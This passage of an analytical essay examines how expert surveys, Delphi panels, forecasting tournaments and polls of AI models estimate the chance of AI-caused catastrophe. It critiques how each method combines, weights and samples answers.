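Multiplying the first two averages gives 5%, well below the true average of 8.1%, because the expert who considers a catastrophe most likely also thinks it would probably be a takeover. The conditional probability consistent with the other two averages is 8.1 ÷ 11, or about 74%. A plain average of the conditional answers gives an expert who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely the same weight as the others.

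This matters for the 2020 survey because its published results don't show whether the more worried respondents considered particular scenarios more likely. The team has both numbers for each respondent and could do the calculation properly.

Multiplying probabilities is riskier when they come from different groups. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, took three forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The forecasts were a 38% chance that the world's population falls by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100, a 46% chance that AI causes such a catastrophe if one happens, and a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people.

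0.38 × 0.46 ≈ 17%, and 0.17 × 0.68 ≈ 12%

The essay uses 12% as a rough estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Forecasters don't have to answer all three questions, so the 12% may not match any single forecaster's beliefs. Individual forecasts also change over time, and the one for AI's share in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* has since been 25%, from 468 forecasters. If the other forecasts stayed the same, this would lower the estimate from 12% to about 6%.

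The essay also estimated the risk if AGI arrives by 2070, to which it gave a 65% probability. It divided 17% by 65% to get 26%. This is correct only if no AI catastrophe happens in cases where AGI arrives later or never. If a quarter of the 17% came from those cases, the answer would be about 20%.

### What went into "other"

"Other" had the highest median, at 20%, but it can cover several scenarios, each of which may be less likely than any named one. If it covers four equally likely scenarios, each gets 5%, while every named scenario had a median of at least 10%. Still, specialists thought the five best-known scenarios left out a good part of the danger. The true share could be higher than 20%, since experiments suggest that people tend to underrate a catch-all option.

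Some respondents described scenarios that were not on the list. According to Clarke and colleagues, nobody had published an account of most of these, and the rest had been studied less than the five listed scenarios. Martin, who had all the descriptions, found several recurring themes. Societies could become fragile by automating critical infrastructure. Values, institutions and human skills could erode over time. AI systems could also run a kind of bureaucracy without human oversight. These scenarios resemble the slow accumulations of harm that compilers often leave out.

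Part of the 20% may also come from the survey's definition, which counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented if someone had built one. One of the team replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so, because respondents may have understood the definition differently.

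The war in this example would have to go under "other", because the survey's "war" scenario requires developments in AI to have contributed. Another reader objected that the definition mixes the dangers of too much AI with those of too little, which call for opposite responses. The team answered that the survey was about what could go wrong, not what to do about it. That is fair, but a risk analyst needs to know what to do, and can't work that out from a single percentage that covers both dangers.

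Clarke and colleagues also accept that the scenarios overlap despite the exclusions. For example, two countries could fight a war with AI weapons, and one side's system could then turn on everyone. This outcome would fit both "war" and "superintelligence", and the survey had no rule for choosing between them. The team said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

### What people did with the results

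The day after publication, a reader added the six medians to a public database of existential risk estimates. Listing them as separate entries makes it easier to forget that they don't add up to 100%.

In 2023, another reader, Maxime Riche, used the survey to compare research fields. Riche matched each scenario with a field that might prevent it and calculated that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this comparison, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one field can reduce several risks. For instance, better cooperation could make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

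Riche replied that uncertainty is no reason to ignore the survey unless better information exists. I agree, but that doesn't answer the objection about fields. The value of a safeguard depends on how much it lowers the probability of each scenario, and the survey included no questions about safeguards. Comparing specific plans instead of whole fields, as Clarke suggested, would at least make it possible to estimate that effect.

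Martin used the survey as a source of scenarios, leaving out those in which AI itself takes over. Martin sorted the rest into war, totalitarianism, decay and "non-anthropocentric disasters", meaning futures that look acceptable but lose most of what could have been valuable. Martin then scored the scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, and ranked war as the biggest threat. Martin acknowledges that these scores come from intuition, so they add one author's opinion to the survey rather than confirming it.

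The new categories also reclassify some familiar scenarios. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, which the 2020 survey would have counted as misuse, now falls under decay because Martin reserves "war" for actual wars. Martin rates decay as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, except for the spread of dangerous weapons. AI leaders privately fear such a pathogen most, but someone who looked only at the category ratings could easily underrate it.

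### Asking AI models the same question

No one appears to have repeated the 2020 survey with a similar group of people. The closest recent equivalent, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), surveyed AI models instead. It asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It also asked each model to choose one of four answers for what the main cause would be if this happened.

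| Main cause | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI ("rogue AI") | 88% |
| Competition that pushes people to use unsafe AI | 10% |
| Accidents and failures within organisations | 1% |
| Malicious use | About 0% |

The 88% is the share of models that chose rogue AI first. First choices reveal as little about probabilities here as the researchers' top worries did in the UCL survey, so the 88% isn't comparable to the 50% that the typical researcher in 2020 gave to misaligned AI. Rogue AI would get 100% even if every model gave it only a 40% chance and every other cause a smaller one. For the same reason, multiplying the models' median risk of 10% by 88% does not give a valid estimate, 8.8%, of the chance of catastrophe from rogue AI.

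The list had no "other" option either, and two of its entries, competition and loss of control, are hard to separate. Both contribute if companies race to release a system nobody can control. Kauk acknowledged in the instructions that causes interact and told the models to pick the most important one.

The models are also much less independent than 241 people would be. Kauk notes that they probably reproduce published opinions, including earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The middle 90% of the models' estimates of overall risk ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human AI researchers who answered the same question. An analyst who treated each model as an expert would see a consensus that doesn't exist among human researchers. The result is still useful for showing which scenario dominates what people have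 written about AI.

### Markets, polls and online calculators

Looser versions of the question circulate online. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, Kendiukhov created a market on how AI would kill everyone if it did. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov reported that the leading option was a slow monopolisation of resources, followed by an engineered pandemic.

A prediction market normally rewards people for being right, but in this case nobody would be alive to collect the reward. One reader therefore called such markets polls in which people with more play money get more votes. The options also describe how people would die rather than who or what would be responsible, so the results can't be compared with those of the 2020 survey.

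Forum polls can have simpler faults, such as showing readers the author's opinions before asking for theirs. A LessWrong poll did this for seven "doom pathways", with opinions ranging from "can't happen" to "virtually certain", so its readers were unlikely to answer independently.

Metaculus has a more careful version, which asks separately about each possible cause of a global catastrophe. The forecast for its catch-all question, "other risks", was 20.6%. This is close to the 20% in the 2020 survey, but it covers catastrophes of every kind, not just those involving AI, and only 30 people had answered. A reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* noticed that the site's forecasts for individual risks added up to the forecast for the total, and asked whether this left little room for unknown risks. Another reader advised against drawing that conclusion. Different people answer each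 question, so the forecasts can be inconsistent.

An online calculator can prevent some of these errors by doing the arithmetic. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents one from 2026 that splits the future into branches where AI makes a catastrophe more likely and branches where it doesn't. Further branches depend on whether the danger comes from one AI or several, and whether the AI understands what it is doing. Users enter the probability of each branch and of a catastrophe within it, and the calculator works out the total probability. It displays conditional and overall probabilities side by side, so users can see which one they are quoting.

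The calculator can also show why two people disagree. In Herrington's example, one user thinks a world with several dangerous AIs has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and another thinks 15%. Adopting the second user's figure would raise the first user's overall estimate by only 2.2 percentage points, because the first user considers such a world 44% likely (0.44 × 5 = 2.2). The two can then decide whether that disagreement is worth arguing about.

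Building the tree led Herrington's group to a scenario they had barely considered, in which a powerful and otherwise well-behaved AI causes a catastrophe by mistake. Readers complained that the tree has no branch for how quickly AI improves or whether governments act. The calculator includes ready-made estimates for well-known people in the debate, but an AI model generated these guesses from their public statements and the people haven't endorsed them, so they are not survey answers.

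## Rating risks over several rounds, and weighting experts by accuracy

Respondents to the 2020 survey of safety researchers answered once, without seeing anyone else's reasons, and every answer counted equally. Some researchers have tried to improve on this by asking experts to rate the same risks several times and showing them what their colleagues wrote between rounds. Others test the experts' accuracy and give more weight to those who do well.

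### How a Delphi study works

Researchers have used the Delphi method since at least the early 1960s. It usually goes like this:

1. The organisers choose a panel and write a questionnaire with fixed definitions, often after trying it out on a few people.
2. Each expert answers alone and explains the answers in writing.
3. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the explanations, without names.
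4. The experts answer again, and can keep their ratings or change them.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

Anonymity helps because people in a meeting tend to defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The written reasons help experts notice when they are picturing different situations. Two experts may disagree about overreliance on AI only because one is thinking of surgeons and the other of lonely teenagers, which they couldn't tell from each other's ratings alone.

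A Delphi panel can also converge for bad reasons. An expert who lowers an estimate from 40% to 20% after seeing that most colleagues gave 10% may have read a good argument, or may just dislike being the outlier.

### What the 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues held their three rounds in September, October and November 2025, using the 24 risk categories from the AI Risk Repository. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 qualified raters.

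Between rounds, the experts could see charts of the group's answers, their colleagues' comments and a summary of the comments. At least one expert clearly read the comments, since they complained that colleagues overlooked how often users provoke chatbots into producing toxic content. An AI model wrote the summary of the comments on misaligned AI, so experts who read only that summary relied on an AI's account of their colleagues' views.

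Experts did not have to pick a single severity level for each risk. They spread 100 points across five levels to show how likely they thought each one was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
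| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

An expert who put 70 points on "substantial", 20 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic" gave a 10% chance of catastrophe. Each expert did this twice per risk, once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards specific to AI ("business as usual") and once assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks ("pragmatic mitigations").

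Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. No risk fell below 5%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With mitigations |
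|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

The drop for competitive dynamics suggests that experts think an AI race is easier to moderate than a concentration of power. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, so one expert may have pictured an international treaty and another a reporting rule. The figures in the last column therefore can't show how much any particular safeguard would help.

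The ranking by average severity also gives too little weight to catastrophe. Misaligned AI missed the top five, although its chance of catastrophe under business as usual was about 17%, higher than that of false information. The average treats the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as equal to the step from "negligible" to "minor". Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of being catastrophic and is otherwise substantial, for an average of 3.4 on the five-point scale. Another is equally likely to be severe or substantial, for an average of 3.5. The second risk ranks higher even though it has no chance of causing a catastrophe. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by damage applies here too, and an analyst should rank these risks by the chance of catastrophe.

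### How much the experts disagreed

The panel also rated who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. It considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable".

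There was no such test for severity, and Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on the chance of catastrophe. An average of 21.5% is consistent with wide disagreement. If 100 of the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities had said 10% and the other 20 had said 79%, the average would be exactly 21.5%, and the confidence interval would run from about 17% to 26%, almost the same as the published one. The real answers were surely less tidy, but the width of the published interval implies a spread about as large as in this example.

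The 21.5% is also easy to misread. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", which mistakes an average probability for a share of people. In the invented example, all 120 experts think it possible that such capabilities cause a catastrophe. The headline also misstates the question, since the experts estimated the chance that such capabilities cause catastrophic harm, not whether AI could develop them.

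### What counts as a catastrophe

The top level of the scale includes very different events. A virus that kills a million people qualifies, and so does a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. Treating the two as equally bad implies that a life is worth $100,000, about a hundredth of the value American regulators commonly use. "Authoritarian lock-in" has the same rating, although Saeri and colleagues concede that it may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

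Some experts may have reached the top level by adding up small losses. One who rated discrimination doubted that pragmatic measures could keep its cost below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would total $100 billion in five years, which meets the financial threshold without any single event that people would call a catastrophe. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. For instance, some patients may miss out on a kidney transplant because of a flawed medical formula, but the alternative may be an expensive test that their insurance won't cover.

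For a risk triplet, an analyst needs the probability of a particular amount of damage. The 21.5% figure is not such a probability, because it mixes deaths, financial losses and political collapse in unknown proportions. A future panel could ask about a million deaths and $100 billion in losses separately, although this would lengthen a survey that was already long.

### Why the 18 risks can't be added up

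It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one overall chance of catastrophe. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, so that one happening didn't change the odds of the others, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Using the five published figures from the table and 10% for the other 13 raises this to 91%. But the risks are not independent. The categories overlap, so the same deaths could count under several of them. At the extreme, every catastrophe would involve dangerous capabilities, and the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the experts' figure for that category. If that figure is right, the chance can't be lower.

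Risks can also be linked through a common cause without sharing any events. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI improves rapidly, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 2% chance. The overall chance for each risk is still 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 85% to about 48%.

The panel's ratings are therefore compatible with a chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere from 21.5% to near certainty. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the ratings as evidence that this chance is high, because they never asked the panel about it and the outcomes are probably correlated. They could have avoided the problem by adding one question about the chance of any AI catastrophe.

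### What the same experts worried about

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts which three of the 24 risks concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

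Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity but wasn't among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th as a concern but only 20th by severity.

One reason may be that people worry about what is already happening. An expert who chose biased decisions and misinformation said "they're already materialising" and don't depend on speculative breakthroughs. That is a sensible reason to act on a risk soon, but it is little evidence of how bad the risk could become. Because the UCL survey asked only for the top worry, its results can't separate urgency from severity.

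Part of the gap may also come from who answered, since only 111 experts were qualified to rate the severity of overreliance. The data are public, so someone could compare the two answers for those 111 alone. If they also worry about overreliance much more than their severity ratings suggest, a difference in who answered can't explain the gap.

### How the estimates compare with forecasts

Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That means within a factor of ten, so any forecast above about 2% would be consistent with 21.5%. They consider forecasting tournaments harder to compare. Tournament participants estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they were forecasting events that kill around 800 million people instead of one million.

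The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a closer comparison. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62%. If such an event happens, experts thought there was a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, though combining medians this way is only approximate.

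The institute's event has the same financial threshold as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, and its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower. It should therefore be more likely, but its 16% probability is lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the gap may come from the Delphi study's inclusion of political harms and gradual losses, and part from the use of means instead of medians. In the invented example of 120 experts, the median is 10%, less than half the mean.

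The Delphi experts may also be more pessimistic or less accurate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasts, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

### Giving accurate experts more weight

*Expert Elicitation* explains that analysts turn to experts when other data don't exist, which makes the experts' accuracy hard to measure. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure it, called the classical model. Experts answer the questions of interest and also some test questions from their own field with known answers.

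For each test question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. For example, an expert asked what losses from cyber-enabled crime the FBI reported for 2025 might answer $12 billion, $18 billion and $30 billion. The true figure was nearly $21 billion, between the middle and high numbers.

Over 20 such questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number. The calibration score measures how well the expert's results match this pattern. According to *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, the score is a p-value, which is roughly the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed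 if the expert's stated probabilities were accurate.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the classical model adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Hanea and Nane describe in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* how the two scores combine into a weight for each expert. In the usual version, the analyst multiplies them.

Three imaginary experts answer the 20 test questions and then estimate the chance that cybercrime losses exceed $100 billion in 2030.

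| | True answers in each of the four ranges | Calibration score | Information score | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 86% | 2% |
| Expert 2 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 14% | 10% |
| Expert 3 | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 2.5 | 0% | 60% |

The combined estimate is 24% with equal weights but about 3% with these weights. Expert 3 gave the narrowest ranges but was wrong so often that their answer of 60% no longer counts.

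Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one study. That comparison favours performance weighting because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. A fairer check sets the weights with some of the test questions and scores the result on the rest. Ideally, the check would use the questions the study was about, but this is rarely possible because their answers stay unknown.

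### The case for equal weights

Luck has a large effect on the weights. Because the calibration score is a p-value, about one in ten perfectly calibrated experts would score 0.10 or lower by chance. Expert 2 could be one of them and still get only a sixth of Expert 1's weight. More test questions make it easier to spot poorly calibrated experts, but the scores of well-calibrated experts would still vary by chance.

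Performance weights are most useful when an analyst needs to know how uncertain an estimate is. For a single best estimate, equal weights often do about as well. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that, compared with averaging the experts' middle estimates, performance-weighted combinations improved predictions by 43% and equally weighted combinations of the experts' full distributions improved them by 29%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from asking for full distributions and combining them, which doesn't require test questions.

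For AI catastrophes, the hardest part of weighting experts by accuracy is choosing the test questions. They have to be about things that have already happened or soon will, such as benchmark scores and crime statistics. An expert could predict those very well and still not know whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers.

### Do accurate forecasters see AI risk differently?

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for such a link. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. They forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, along with many shorter-term developments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters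 get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
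| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, where the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The AI experts may have understood their field better than the superforecasters did, or experts in general may just expect their own field to advance quickly.

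Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including AI. Giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would therefore have had little effect on the tournament's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the results favor neither the worried nor the unworried participants.

Forecasting skill may still be relevant to AI risk despite this result. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. A forecaster who followed that rule would do well on such questions but could never predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

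Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between groups. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, while the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. This is a good reason to use a large panel with equal weights, at least until someone finds test questions that separate good judges of AI risk from bad ones.

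Such questions may be hard to find. In a later study, the institute brought together people who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and people who put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The institute expects the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

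### The newest estimates

The institute's current panel answers new questions every few months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the panel's median estimates with the median forecast of four leading AI models on a similar question in September.

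| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, without an assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, without an assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimates depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve, and forecasters have tended to get that wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If the panel still underestimates progress, its overall figures are probably too low. Going by the medians, an expert who became certain of rapid progress would raise the estimate for 2100 from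 5% to 10%.

Todd's results also show how much the weights depend on the test questions. Questions about recent AI progress would give company leaders and AI experts more weight than superforecasters, while questions about elections and wars would probably give superforecasters more. Predicting how quickly AI improves is also a different skill from predicting whether people will keep it under control.

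The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel, at first reported predictions of how other people would answer as if they were probabilities of the events themselves. Readers noticed the error, and the institute corrected it. The "one in five" headline involved much the same confusion, but in the opposite direction.

The four AI models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers don't yet know how far this extends to less conventional ones. Because a model can answer thousands of test questions, researchers can measure its calibration far more precisely than that of a human expert who has answered 20. But they can't measure its calibration on catastrophes of this size, because AI has never caused one.

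## Who answers, who does not, and what is left out

However carefully an analyst combines experts' answers, the result depends on whom the organisers invited, who replied and what those people were willing to say. The effect can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arose because people who already worry about extinction are more likely to attend such an event.

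### Whom AI Impacts invites

The researchers' 5% comes from AI Impacts, whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has surveyed the field four times since 2016. The 2023 survey is the latest with full results; AI Impacts lists the 2024 results as "coming soon".

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and looked for their email addresses. Of the 20,066 addresses they found, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team also paid $50 per response, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. Both measures help to reach people with no strong opinions about AI risk, who may still reply for the payment. The UCL team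 offered no payment, and its results include only about 4% of the people it invited.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list of conferences omits the main ones on AI ethics. Adding them would probably raise concern about harms such as discrimination, but it's hard to say how it would change the extinction estimates.

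Inviting more AI safety researchers would almost certainly raise those estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case a survey of the whole field understates the danger. But if people learn the arguments because they are already worried, a survey of safety specialists may overstate it.

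Everyone on these lists also chose to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That probably makes forecasts of powerful AI too early, but its effect on estimates of danger is unclear, because people who expect powerful AI to arrive soon have more reason to worry about it, while people who expect a disaster may avoid the field.

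### What the questions allow people to say

Each respondent in 2023 received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", from extremely good to extremely bad. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents were told to assume that such machines would exist one day.

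| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

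Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the answers to the question about it should be no higher than those to the first question. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first question. The difference between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An analyst should therefore treat 5% and 10% as two measurements of much the same opinion.

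Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to questions that assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, an assumption not every researcher accepts. That is a fair complaint about the last row of the table, but it can't explain the 5% median, because the other three questions don't make this assumption and their medians are as high or higher.

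Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. This omission is a serious problem for risk analysts, because two people who both entered 5% could have been thinking of different scenarios, such as a pathogen and robot armies.

The survey did ask about particular scenarios, but only about how much concern they deserve over the next 30 years. Of the 11 scenarios that 1,345 respondents rated, these five had the largest shares who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

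| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI helps to spread false information | 86% |
| People use AI to manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

When given a list of scenarios, most researchers share the AI leaders' fear of engineered viruses to some degree. Grace and colleagues point out that the ratings don't show whether people consider a scenario likely, disastrous or both.

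### Do the organisers' interests matter?

AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and regards AI as a major threat to humanity. Scientific American reports that some researchers suspect this funding influenced the survey questions. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They object that asking for probabilities hides the variety of researchers' views.

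Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the survey's money is paid to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then distort the results. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

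The funders' interests probably explain why the survey includes questions about extinction better than they explain the answers. The full questionnaire is public, so a sceptical team could put the same questions to its own sample. O'Donovan and colleagues also have interests, since they study science and society and want the public to have more say over AI. Their open question produced a wide range of everyday worries, which supports that aim. Neither team necessarily did anything wrong, but each designed a survey well suited to finding the concerns that team was interested in.

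The complaint about variety is weaker, because Grace and colleagues publish the spread of the answers as well as the averages. The standard deviation for the main extinction question is 23 percentage points, more than four times the median. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 9% of respondents in the 2022 survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance, up from 3% in 2016.

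### Who bothers to reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts reached in 2023 didn't answer. To see who they were, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't.

| Group | Likelihood of replying, compared with the average | How their answers differed | Effect on the extinction figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | Same median as academics (5%) | Little or none |
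| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, good or bad | Slightly too high, if anything |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | No clear difference in when they expect human-level AI | Unknown, probably small |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% | Higher median among those who studied there (10%) | Too low |

The result for highly cited researchers fits Mitchell's suspicion that such surveys mostly attract junior people with fewer emails to answer. Mitchell ignored the invitation because it came from strangers and asked for more work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, in which respondents also had less citation impact than non-respondents and more often worked in universities.

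Public records don't show what non-respondents believe. Grace's team made a similar comparison for the 2016 survey, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) acknowledges that it couldn't rule out bias from unmeasured characteristics. People who fear AI may be more likely to answer, so Grace looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have caused the overall result.

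Among people who had thought a lot about the subject, the median was 9%. In one of the paper's tables, 71% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but in another, their median for that outcome is 5%. These two figures can't both be right, so the 71% isn't reliable evidence that thinking about AI makes people pessimistic.

Grace's check can also detect only an excess of worried people, not a shortage of people who have considered the danger and dismissed it. One person the survey missed was Dietterich, who read the questions and then declined to answer. Grace responds that only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which implies about 490 people. If all of them had answered and given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share of respondents giving it at least 5% would have fallen from 58% to 49%, and the median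 would have fallen to just below 5%.

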